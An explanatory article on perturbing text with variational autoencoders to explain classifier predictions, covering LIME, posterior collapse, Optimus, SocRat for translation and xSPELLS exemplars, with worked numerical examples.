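# Perturbing text with variational autoencoders to find what a classifier relies on

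## How a variational autoencoder produces variations of a text

A text classifier is a program that labels text, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not spam. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learned the task from labelled examples instead of following rules someone wrote down. A network can reach high accuracy by relying on something irrelevant, such as a name or a line of formatting that happened to appear with one label in the training data. Its developers therefore want to know which features of a text the label depended on.

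One way to find out what a classifier relies on is to change a text and see whether its label changes. If a review keeps its label when the film's title is changed but loses it when "dull" is changed to "tense", that is evidence that the classifier relies on the adjective and not on the title. Most of the difficulty is in making good altered texts.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), one source of text variations, is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a text into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into text. The list is called the latent vector, each number in it is a latent dimension, and the latent space is the set of all possible lists. Shifting the numbers a little before decoding produces a text that resembles the original without repeating it.

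### Deleting words

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which doesn't use a VAE. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it. LIME explains one prediction at a time and treats the classifier as a black box, a model that one can query but not look inside. For a text with *d* distinct words, it works as follows.

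1. Represent the text as a row of *d* ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Turn a random selection of the ones into zeros and delete the matching words.
3. Run the black box on the shortened text and record the probability of the label.
4. Repeat this many times, and give each shortened text a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares, with a cap on how many words may have a nonzero coefficient.

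The shortened texts form the neighbourhood of the original. The linear model is the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the presence of that word raises the probability of the label.

The method can expose a classifier's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME traced one of its predictions to the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

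According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), deleting words is still the normal way to apply LIME to text. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that some versions instead replace the word with a placeholder such as "UNK". Both methods have the same two weaknesses.

Short texts have too few variants for LIME. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME picks a number from 1 to the number of distinct words in the text, with each value equally likely, then deletes that many distinct words at random. A text of four distinct words has only 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shortened versions, including the empty text. LIME draws 5,000 samples by default, according to *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), so it produces the same 15 texts repeatedly. About a quarter of the samples are empty. Texts this short occur in SST-2, a standard set of labelled phrases and sentences from film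 reviews.

The other weakness is that the variants are often ungrammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which deletion can reduce to "movie bad". The classifier learned from natural sentences, so its output on fragments depends on how it happens to extrapolate. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines the general problem as explanations resting on counterfactuals (inputs altered to test whether the prediction changes) that lie outside the model's training distribution.

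Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Double Trouble* that an average LIME variant has lost half its words and often contains large grammatical errors, whereas deleting a single word lowers a classifier's accuracy only marginally. However, accuracy on the shortened texts doesn't cleanly measure the harm from broken grammar, because deletion also removes words that carried the sentiment.

A better test is to repair the grammar and see whether the explanations improve. Pham and colleagues used BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, to put a likely word into each gap that LIME had made. They then removed the words that each method ranked as most important, retrained the classifier without them and measured how far its accuracy fell. By this measure, filling the gaps gave consistently better explanations than plain deletion. But the explanations didn't agree any better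 with the words that human annotators had marked, and the researchers found no benefit from filling the gap when only one word was missing at a time. Natural variants seem to matter mostly when a method changes a lot of the text at once.

The same experiments showed that a feature can go undetected when the generator of fluent variants rarely changes it. When "stepping" is hidden in the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT assigns it a probability of 0.98. BERT therefore nearly always puts the original word back, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the word gets an importance score near zero. The score stays near zero even after someone scrambles the weights of the classifier's final layer.

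### Encoder, sampling, decoder

An ordinary autoencoder maps a text to a point and back, but moving the point fails as a way to vary the text because training does not constrain the space between the points. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, encoded "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" with an ordinary autoencoder and decoded points on the line between them. One result was "horses are to buy any animal".

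The VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, developed and tried out on images, replaces the point with a small cloud. Training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder reads a text *x* and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent dimension. Together they describe a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over latent vectors, written q(z | x).
2. A random number ε comes from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent value is z = μ + σ × ε, separately for each dimension.
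3. The decoder takes z and computes how probable the original text is, p(x | z).
4. An optimiser adjusts both networks so as to raise a score, and the next text follows.

Suppose the encoder gives μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for some dimension. A draw of ε = 0.6 makes z = 1.3, and a draw of ε = −1.2 makes z = 0.4. The decoder has to recover the same text from both values, so it learns to map values near 1 to that text or similar ones. Writing z as μ + σ × ε also keeps the randomness separate from the encoder's outputs, so the optimiser can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the score.

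The score has two terms:

score(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction term, E[ log p(x | z) ], is the average log-probability of the original text over the possible draws of z. It is higher when the two networks reproduce the text more accurately. The other term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution over z lies from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is normally the standard normal distribution. The whole score is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the text, so raising it also makes the VAE a better model of the data.

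Kingma and Welling derive a formula for the KL term when both distributions are Gaussian. For one dimension it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this gives ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Of the total, 0.50 comes from moving the centre of the cloud away from zero and 0.32 from making the cloud narrower than the prior. A cloud with the same centre and σ = 0.05 would give 3.0 nats.

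The term is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the dimension has the same distribution for every text and carries no information about any of them. Recording information about a text therefore increases the term, and it lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction improves by more than that increase. Because the term grows as μ moves away from 0 or σ shrinks below 1, the clouds of different texts crowd together around the origin and overlap. The decoder is then trained on points from nearly all of that region, and a point between two texts tends to decode to a sentence.

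This smoothness makes reconstruction less accurate. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports that a model whose KL term had a constant weight of only 0.001 behaved like an ordinary autoencoder. In the same experiments, models that reproduced their inputs better tended to have a less continuous latent space and generated worse sentences from it. Ideally, a model used to explain a classifier would produce both a faithful copy of the text and sensible neighbours around it, but the training objective trades one off against the other.

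### Posterior collapse

Kingma and Welling worked with images. Text is harder, partly because words are discrete. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "kitchen" to "apartment". As the latent vector z changes smoothly, so do the decoder's probabilities for each word, but the word it writes stays the same until another becomes more probable. A small change in z may therefore leave the text untouched, while a slightly larger one may change three words at once.

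The more serious trouble comes from the decoder. A text decoder writes one word at a time, and each time it takes the preceding words as input. After "i went to the" a good language model can guess a lot about the next word with no help from z. Bowman and colleagues, who built the first widely used VAE for sentences out of two recurrent networks, found that most of their training runs ended with the encoder giving the same output, μ = 0 and σ = 1, for every sentence. The KL term was then zero, and the decoder had become an ordinary language model. This failure is posterior collapse, or KL vanishing. ("Posterior" is the statistical name for the distribution over z given a text.)

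They attribute it to timing. Early in training, z is mostly noise, and the decoder improves fastest by ignoring it and learning common word sequences. Once the decoder ignores z, the encoder receives almost no signal about how to make z useful, while the KL term still penalizes any information in it. Neither network can then improve the score by changing alone. The early VAEs for images avoided this problem because their decoders predicted each pixel independently and could not do well without z.

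A collapsed VAE is useless for perturbing texts. Its samples may be good English, but they are unrelated to the input sentence, and moving the latent vector doesn't change them in a controlled way. Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies.

**KL annealing** multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the encoder can store information without penalty, and the decoder learns to use that information before the penalty takes effect. The KL term typically rises sharply, falls steeply as the weight increases, and then slowly climbs again as the encoder learns more compact ways to store the important information. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) increased the weight linearly over the first 20,000 of a million training steps.

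Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing a random share of the preceding words with "UNK" during training, so the decoder must get the missing information from z. The same 2018 experiments dropped 30% of the words. Too much dropout makes the output ungrammatical. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the preceding words, their model produced strings such as "i i hear some of of of".

The remedies helped a little. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the sentence VAE ended with a KL term of 2 nats per sentence, out of a total loss of 101. Two nats are enough to distinguish about seven equally likely kinds of sentence. When all preceding words were hidden, the KL term rose to 15, but the language model became much worse. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) calls the two techniques "moderately successful tricks".

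### Optimus

Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built *Optimus*, which they describe as the first large-scale pretrained VAE for language. Earlier language VAEs were small recurrent networks trained from scratch. Optimus starts from two existing models, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, as the decoder. Each has 12 layers and somewhat over 100 million parameters.

BERT puts a special marker in front of every sentence, and the vector of 768 numbers it computes for this marker serves as a summary of the sentence. A matrix multiplication reduces this summary to the latent vector z, which can enter GPT-2 in two ways. In the first, called "memory", a matrix expands z into twelve vectors, one per layer, and GPT-2 can attend to them at each layer just as it attends to earlier words. In the second, another matrix turns z into a vector that is added to the embedding of every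 word. Memory worked much better in the paper's tests, probably because it makes z available at every layer, and using both worked slightly better still.

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues repeated the annealing cycle ten times. In each cycle the KL weight stayed at 0 for the first half, rose to 1 over the next quarter and remained at 1 for the last quarter. They also set a floor λ on the KL of each dimension. Reducing a dimension's KL below λ does not lower the loss, so training does not push the model to remove the last information from that dimension. They trained on about two million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

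A common check for collapse is the number of active units, which are latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably from text to text. Optimus had 32 on each of four datasets, while a small VAE trained with a single round of annealing had between 0 and 2. Another small model also reached 32 by training first as a plain autoencoder and then applying a KL floor, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. The pretrained networks clearly improved the language, however. On the Penn Treebank, the second small model had a perplexity of 97 (roughly, the number of words that remained plausible at each step), and Optimus with λ = 0.5 had 27.

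Li and colleagues say that a compact latent vector cannot hold all of a long or complex sentence, and that their model, Optimus, controls only sentences of moderate length. They also stopped training it while the reconstruction error was still falling. Even so, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) still uses Optimus as a baseline for newer designs.

### Moving the latent vector

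A latent perturbation changes a text's latent vector and then decodes the result. There are three basic ways to do this. As an example, an invented text has the latent vector (1.0, −0.4, 0.2).

*Sampling* adds random noise to every dimension and might give (1.2, −0.5, 0.0). The noise can use the encoder's σ or a larger one. For the input "i went to the kitchen", the VAE of Bowman and colleagues produced "i went to my apartment", "i looked around the room" and "i turned back to the table". Many such samples form a neighbourhood, and one can fit a surrogate model to it, as LIME does with its shortened texts.

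*Interpolation* moves in a straight line from the first text's latent vector, z₁, to a second text's, z₂: z(t) = (1 − t) z₁ + t z₂, with t going from 0 to 1. If the second vector is (−1.0, 0.6, 0.2), the halfway point is (0.0, 0.1, 0.2). When the classifier gives the two texts different labels, the label must change somewhere along the line, and the sentences on either side of the change are natural candidates for an explanation. Li and colleagues interpolated from a sentence about children looking at water to one about two people playing soccer. In the intermediate texts, people replaced the children and ducks replaced the water before soccer appeared.

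*Editing one dimension* changes one number and keeps the rest fixed, so (1.0, −0.4, 0.2) might become (1.0, 1.5, 0.2). If the classifier's output then changes, this suggests that the classifier relies on whatever that dimension controls. The inference is less reliable when the dimension controls several properties, and a basic VAE does not guarantee disentanglement, in which each dimension controls a single property.

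With any of these moves, a short distance in latent space may be a large change for the classifier. Bowman and colleagues noticed that sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar latent vectors. A sentiment classifier should give those two sentences opposite labels, so it would be a mistake to call it fragile for doing so.

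Decoded samples also tend to change several things together. "I looked around the room" differs from "i went to the kitchen" in its verb, preposition and place, so if the label changed, we could not tell which difference was responsible. Mihaila and colleagues make this objection to explainers that let a large language model paraphrase freely. Their own method fixes which words may change and has the language model replace only those. On 50 film-review sentences, they compared each method's ranking of words with the words that people had marked as important. Their method scored 0.681 and free paraphrase 0.439, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5. Agreement with people does not prove that an explanation fits the classifier, which may rely on words no person would choose. But the objection to changing several things at once does not depend on these scores, and it applies equally to a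 VAE.

The perturbed latent vector can go to either of two places.

The decoder can generate a new text for the classifier to label. This works even without access to the classifier's internals, and a person can read the generated text. But because words are discrete, a gradual change to the latent code may leave the text unchanged for a while and then alter much of it at once.

A VAE can also learn to encode and decode a classifier's internal vectors instead of sentences. A classifier built on BERT computes a vector for the text, called the text representation, and a final classification layer turns that vector into label probabilities. The VAE's decoder outputs a slightly different text representation, which goes straight to the classification layer. Small moves in latent space then produce small changes in probability, and there is no word-by-word decoder that could learn to ignore z.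 This method requires access to the classifier's internals. The changed vector also need not correspond to any sentence, so users need another way to interpret the change.

### The reconstruction baseline

In both settings the classifier receives the decoder's output, and encoding and decoding can change a text even when the latent vector is not perturbed. Bowman and colleagues decoded the unperturbed means of three sentences. "I went to the kitchen" came back intact, but "how are you doing?" became "what are you doing?", and "we looked out at the setting sun" became "they were laughing at the same time". Longer sentences came back less faithfully.

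Suppose a classifier rated the sentence about the sunset as positive, and a perturbed version turned out neutral. It would be natural to credit the perturbation. But the sunset had already disappeared in the reconstruction. The remedy is to run the classifier three times: on the original, on the text encoded and decoded with no perturbation, and on the perturbed version. The prediction on the unperturbed copy is the reconstruction baseline. The total change then splits into two parts:

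perturbed − original = (reconstruction − original) + (perturbed − reconstruction)

The following probabilities of the label "positive" are invented.

| Review | Original | Reconstruction | Perturbed | Total change | Due to reconstruction | Due to perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.37 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.32 | +0.31 |

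Review A supports the conclusion that the perturbed feature matters a great deal. Review B looks identical without the reconstruction column, but there the autoencoder lost something the classifier relied on, and the perturbation added almost nothing. In review C, the perturbation moved the probability by 0.31 but cancelled the change caused by the reconstruction, so the total change is close to zero and makes the feature seem irrelevant.

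Even after the subtraction, the measured effect of a perturbation may differ from its effect on the original review in B and C, where the classifier scores the reconstruction and the review quite differently. This is because a feature that matters in one sentence can be redundant in another. The figures are therefore most trustworthy where the reconstruction gap is small, as in A, and a study that reports only average changes should also report the average gap. The baseline must also use the same decoding procedure as the perturbed versions. If the decoder always picks the most likely word for the reconstruction but samples words at random for the perturbed texts, the difference between them includes the effect of the random sampling.

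## Resampling sentences to explain translation systems: SocRat

A classifier gives a text one label, but a translation system returns a whole sentence, so there is no single label probability to explain. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) address this in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. Their system, SocRat (structured-output causal rationalizer), fits a separate model for each word of the original translation to predict whether that word still appears when the input sentence changes. SocRat is an early example of using a VAE to perturb text in order to explain a black box.

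To explain why a system translates "She reads books" into German as "Sie liest Bücher", SocRat generates variations of the English sentence, has the system translate them all, and fits one model for each word of the original translation. It needs only the translated text, so the translator can be a commercial service that returns no probabilities, or even a person.

### The algorithm

For an input sentence *x* and its output *y*, SocRat works as follows.

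1. SocRat encodes *x* and samples latent vectors around the mean μ, with the encoder's variance multiplied by a factor α.
2. The decoder turns each latent vector into a sentence, and the black box translates it.
3. SocRat records which words of *x* survive in each variation, as a row of ones and zeros, and which words of *y* survive in its translation.
4. For each word of *y*, a Bayesian logistic regression predicts survival from the row of ones and zeros.
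5. The regression coefficients become the weights of links between input words and output words, and an optimiser sorts the linked words into groups.

The factor α sets how far the variations can differ from the original sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola print 15 variations of "Students said they looked forward to his class", in order of increasing α. An early one only replaces "class" with "history". The last, "What said they can miss them as too", is ungrammatical and has little to do with the original. A small α keeps the variations close to the sentence but may leave some words unchanged in nearly every sample, while a large α varies all the words but gives the translator nonsense.

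They trained a VAE with 400 latent dimensions on 10 million English sentences from a standard translation dataset. They began phasing in the sampling noise at the second epoch (pass through the data) and started KL annealing at the eighth.

### The regression step on three words

Suppose SocRat has 80 variations of "She reads books", and the output word to explain is "liest". The counts below are invented. "She" remains in half of the variations in each row and makes no difference.

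| "reads" survives | "books" survives | Variations | Translations with "liest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20 | 18 |
| yes | no | 20 | 18 |
| no | yes | 20 | 2 |
| no | no | 20 | 2 |

The match isn't perfect because words have more than one translation. "She reads law" contains "reads" but may be translated with "studiert", and the translation of "She is reading novels" still uses "liest" even though "reads" is gone.

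Logistic regression adds up a constant and a coefficient for each surviving input word, and treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds that the output word appears:

log odds("liest") = b + θ₁ · [She] + θ₂ · [reads] + θ₃ · [books]

Each bracket is 1 if the word remains in the sentence and 0 if it does not. With "reads" in the sentence, the odds of "liest" are 18 to 2, so the log-odds are about 2.2. Without it, the odds are 2 to 18 and the log-odds are about −2.2. The best fit therefore has b ≈ −2.2 and θ₂ ≈ 4.4, which is the weight of the link from "reads" to "liest". The coefficients for "She" and "books" are zero, so their links to "liest" get no weight.

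The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over the coefficients, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. It returns a distribution for each coefficient instead of a single value. The width of this distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is, and SocRat uses it in the grouping step.

### Grouping the words

A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation has 400 possible links, too many to read. SocRat therefore divides the words into groups that each contain input and output words, keeping the total weight of the links between groups as low as possible. Limits on group size prevent it from simply putting every word into one group.

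Some weights are much less certain than others, so the cost of a grouping has a second part:

cost = (total weight of the cut links) + (the largest total uncertainty of any Γ cut links)

The user chooses the value of Γ. Suppose one grouping cuts a link of weight 0.5 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and another cuts a link of weight 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. With Γ = 0, only the weights count, and the optimiser chooses the first grouping because its total is lower, 0.5 against 0.8. With Γ = 1, the uncertainties are added, the totals become 2.0 and 0.9, and the optimiser chooses the second. The extra term stops the optimiser from separating two words merely because the samples gave little information about them.

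Finding the exact minimum can take too long for large graphs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola loosened the solver's tolerance from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, accepting slightly worse solutions. This barely changed the groups and made the step orders of magnitude faster.

### A test with known answers

Explanations of translations are hard to score because nobody knows what the system relied on. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore began with a simpler black box, a dictionary that maps English words to their pronunciations. SocRat had to work out which letters (the input tokens) produce which phonemes, or speech sounds (the output tokens). They compared its links with 100 dictionary pairs they had aligned by hand. SocRat's alignment error rate was about ten points higher than that of a specialised alignment program, used in an "oracle" version that ran on the whole dictionary.

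That is a good result for a method that was not built to produce alignments, but the test did not use a VAE. The variations were other dictionary words within a small edit distance of the original (a few inserted, deleted or replaced letters). The test supports the regression and the partitioning, but it does not show whether VAE samples are good enough to use with them.

The edit-distance variations were probably also easier to work with. Words a few letters apart share most of their letters, so the regression often has examples in which one letter changes and the others don't. By contrast, the 15 printed variations of the sentence about the students lose an average of 2.8 of its eight words, and the later ones lose five or six.

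### Translators, attention and bias

The translation experiments did use the VAE. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained English-to-German translations from three black boxes: Microsoft's Azure translation service, a neural model built with the open-source toolkit OpenNMT, and a native German speaker. The three translations of the sentence about the students differed, but SocRat grouped the words similarly in each, roughly along the sentence's two clauses.

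These explanations were assessed only by inspecting the graphs, not with a score. The links were stronger overall for the human than for the machines, but the human was told to translate word for word wherever a variation made no sense, and many variations didn't. Translating word for word ties each German word to one English word, which produces strong links. The stronger links may therefore reflect the instructions rather than a person translating more consistently.

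For each output word, the neural model computes a weighted average of its encodings of the source words. People often read these weights, called attention weights, as a record of what the model used. The groups that SocRat found broadly agreed with groups made from the attention weights, although SocRat drew weaker links for function words such as "to" and "for".

The value of this agreement depends on whether attention explains the model's output. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a German-to-English OpenNMT model with the same number of layers and the same layer size as the one SocRat explained. They changed the attention weights for one output word at a time, either shuffling them, making them all equal or removing the source word with the largest weight. In one example, the model still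 translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with no attention on "verfügbar". For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, the output stayed the same under at least one of the three changes. These percentages are lower bounds, since other changes might have left the output the same for more words.

Attention is thus a poor guide to function words and a better one to content words. When Moradi and colleagues let the model attend only to the source word with the largest weight, the model still produced 83% of content words unchanged. So SocRat's agreement with attention on content words is some evidence in SocRat's favour. The two methods disagree on "to" and "for", and attention weights can't show which method is right there.

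Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also used SocRat to look for faults. They trained a deliberately mediocre dialogue model on film subtitles, and in some of its replies it seemed to have understood the question. SocRat's graph for one such reply showed hardly any influence from words other than "What" and "you", which suggests that the model had memorised a response to a type of question.

They then turned to bias in translation. In the first test, they planted a spurious association in an otherwise normal English–French corpus and used SocRat to trace its effect in a model trained on that corpus. The second test examined Azure's translations into French, which often requires a choice of gender that English leaves open. For example, "dancer" must become "danseur" or "danseuse". Azure's choices followed stereotypes, and SocRat linked the gendered French words to gender-neutral English words. The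 planted association is the stronger test because its cause is known. For Azure, the graph only suggests a cause, which anyone can check by changing just the English word it points to and translating the sentence again.

### Words that change together

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the grouped words as causally related. This is partly fair, because SocRat changes the input and reruns the system. If the system is deterministic, any difference between two outputs is caused by the difference between the two inputs. The causal description is harder to justify when SocRat attributes that effect to particular words.

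The regression's only inputs are the ones and zeros that record which original words survived. It can separate two words only if the generator sometimes keeps one and loses the other. A VAE has learned from natural text, where words depend on one another, and it tends to change them in bundles. In the 15 printed variations of the sentence about the students, "looked" and "forward" are distributed like this:

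| | "forward" survives | "forward" lost |
|---|---|---|
| "looked" survives | 6 | 3 |
| "looked" lost | 0 | 6 |

"Forward" never appears without "looked" in the variations, so they contain no information about how the translator handles "forward" alone. To estimate its effect, the regression assumes that the effects of the two words add up. "They" appears in 14 of the 15 variations, so the estimate of its importance depends on a single sentence, which is also missing four other words.

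In the worst case, two words always change together. In "She reads books", for example, the VAE might always replace the verb and object as a pair, giving "She drinks tea" or "She drives cars". Suppose 40 variations keep both "reads" and "books", and 36 of their translations contain "liest", while another 40 lose both words, and 4 of their translations contain it. The log odds are still 2.2 and −2.2, but the data now determine only the sum θ₂ + θ₃ = 4.4. A model that assigns all 4.4 to "reads" fits perfectly, and so does one that assigns it all to "books", which the translator ignores when it chooses "liest".

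How the credit is split depends on the prior. A Gaussian prior splits it evenly because it penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 19.4 if one word gets everything and 9.7 if each gets 2.2. The same happens in ridge regression, a linear regression with the same kind of penalty. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* gives the rule that each of *k* identical predictors receives 1/*k* of the coefficient that one of them would receive alone.

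More samples from the same VAE don't help, because they leave the difference between the two coefficients as uncertain as it was under the prior. SocRat's uncertainty estimates partly reflect this, since both links get wide margins. But the partitioning step treats each link's margin separately, so it loses the fact that if one coefficient is large, the other must be small. It will probably produce a group that links "reads" and "books" to "liest" and "Bücher". That link is correct for the group as a whole, but a reader would be wrong to infer that "books" helped to produce "liest".

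The row of ones and zeros also doesn't record replacements or additions. A zero for "class" shows that the word is gone, but not whether "history", "meal" or "cities" replaced it, and the translator may treat these quite differently. One variation begins "Some students said they really went", but the row has no entry for "some" or "really". If "really" changes the translation, the regression attributes the change to whichever original words are missing from that variation.

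Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show that the difficulty also arises outside SocRat. Their example is a function that returns the first of its two inputs and ignores the second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs. They divide it using Shapley values, which credit each input with the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over all orders of revealing the inputs. Each input gets 0.25 if the calculation fills in an unknown input from its correlation with the known one, but the first gets 0.5 and the second gets nothing if the unknown input is drawn independently. Janzing and colleagues argue that only the independent draw matches an intervention on the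 function's inputs.

Perturbing features independently also has a drawback, because it creates inputs that never occur in reality. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to break or keep the correlations between features depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley values of both kinds, and set the top-ranked features to their average. The ranking that broke the correlations lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because it picked out features the model used. The ranking that kept the correlations did better when the aim was to find which genes determined a simulated drug response. What a translation system relies on is a question about the model, as in the loan case, but VAE sampling keeps the correlations.

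Later work on generated text mostly drops the VAE but keeps the regression. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain a language model's answer by deleting sentences from the documents it was given, keeping each sentence independently with probability one half. They fit one sparse linear model to the probability of the whole answer, and in one example 32 deletion patterns were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This avoids SocRat's separate regression for every output word, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoid that requirement by measuring how similar each new output is to the original, which also yields a single number.

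Under the sampling rule in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, LIME first picks how many words to delete, so its deletions are not quite independent. In a long text, the survival of any two words has a correlation of about one third. But all four combinations of keeping or deleting the two words remain common, so the regression can separate their effects. Deleting whole sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, also leaves the remaining sentences grammatical. Deleting single words doesn't, so a word-level method has to choose between variations that read naturally and variations that separate the words' effects.

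## Example and counter-example sentences for short-text classifiers: xSPELLS

SocRat converts its sampled sentences into weights for individual words, and these weights are unreliable when the VAE changes several words together. xSPELLS (explaining sentiment prediction generating exemplars in the latent space) shows the user the sentences instead. When a classifier labels a tweet as hate speech, xSPELLS returns five generated sentences that the classifier also labels as hate speech (exemplars) and five that it labels as neutral (counter-exemplars). The user compares the two groups to work out what the classifier is responding to.

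*Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020), a conference paper, introduced xSPELLS and tested it on two datasets. *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal article, added three datasets, a pretrained autoencoder and a rule for choosing varied counter-exemplars.

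The forerunner of xSPELLS is ABELE, a method for images that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) presented in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. ABELE samples images from the latent space of an adversarial autoencoder and fits a decision tree to the labels the black box gives them. It returns exemplars, counter-exemplars and a map of the image areas that count for or against the label.

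### From one text to ten sentences

Lampridis and colleagues illustrate xSPELLS with the text "the stupid brown fox", which a black-box classifier labels as hate speech. With the settings from their experiments, the method works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the text into a latent vector *z*.
2. xSPELLS draws 600 random latent vectors and keeps the 200 nearest to *z* in straight-line distance.
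3. The decoder turns these vectors into sentences, such as "stupid red dog" and "cute red cat", and the black box labels each sentence.
4. If one label makes up less than 40% of the neighbourhood, a procedure called SMOTE adds artificial latent vectors between existing ones that have the rarer label.
5. A decision tree learns to predict the black box's label from the latent vector.
6. xSPELLS finds the leaf of the tree that *z* falls into. The five nearest vectors that share this leaf and the original label supply the exemplars. The counter-exemplars come from vectors outside the leaf that have a different label.
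7. xSPELLS lists the five most frequent words in each group.

For the fox, the exemplars include "stupid brown fox" and "stupid red dog", and the counter-exemplars include "lovely brown cat" and "cute red cat". The frequent words are "stupid", "silly" and "fox" in the exemplars and "lovely", "cute" and "cat" in the counter-exemplars.

The decision tree is the surrogate model. Each split in the tree compares one latent dimension with a threshold, and every path through the tree is a rule. An invented example is "if dimension 12 is below 0.4 and dimension 310 is above −1.1, the label is hate speech". Lampridis and colleagues took this idea from LORE, a method for explaining decisions about tables of data. Rules about tables are readable because the columns have names like "age" or "income". Latent dimensions have no names, so xSPELLS uses the rule to select sentences and doesn't show it to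 the user.

The tree has little effect on which counter-exemplars xSPELLS selects. A vector with a different label can share a leaf with *z* only if the tree misclassifies that vector. According to the published figures, the tree misclassifies about 2% of the neighbourhood, or four vectors out of 200. So it excludes at most a handful of possible counter-exemplars, and the simple version of xSPELLS would return nearly the same ones if it took the five nearest vectors with a different label. The tree has more influence on the exemplars, since vectors with the original label may be spread over several leaves.

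A vector can also be among the 200 nearest and still be far from *z*. The small VAEs in the experiments had 500 latent dimensions. Suppose the 600 vectors come from the standard normal prior and *z* lies at the origin. The average distance from *z* is then about 22.4, and the nearest vector is about 20.2 away, only a tenth closer. Points at this distance differ from *z* in almost every dimension, so keeping the nearest third does little to ensure that the decoded sentences resemble the text. A related objection, that random sampling explores such a space poorly, motivated *XPROAX*, a rival method from 2021.

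### Choosing varied counter-exemplars

The five nearest counter-exemplars may be near-copies of one another. The journal version therefore chooses a set *S* of at most five candidates that maximises

h(S) = |N(S)| − λ × (sum of the distances from *z* to the members of *S*)

Here N(*S*) contains every point that is among the five nearest neighbours of some member of *S*, where each member counts as its own neighbour. A new member adds five points to N(*S*), or fewer if its neighbours overlap with those of members already chosen. The first term therefore rewards a set that is spread out, and the second penalises sentences far from the original text. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Lampridis and colleagues use λ = 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance from *z* to the nearest candidate.

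Checking every possible set would take too long, so a greedy algorithm adds one candidate at a time. It counts the distance penalty twice, which allows a proof that the result is never too far from the best one. (Its score is at least half the best set's coverage minus the best set's penalty.) With the chosen λ, the gain from adding a candidate simplifies to

gain = (newly covered points) − (distance from *z*) / d₀

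In an invented example, three candidates each have five neighbours. A is the nearest, at distance 2, so its gain is 5 − 1 = 4 and the algorithm picks it first. B is at distance 2.2 but shares four of its neighbours with A, so after A is picked, B's gain is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. C is at distance 4 and shares no neighbours with A, so its gain is 5 − 2 = 3. The algorithm picks C next, although C is almost twice as far from the text as B.

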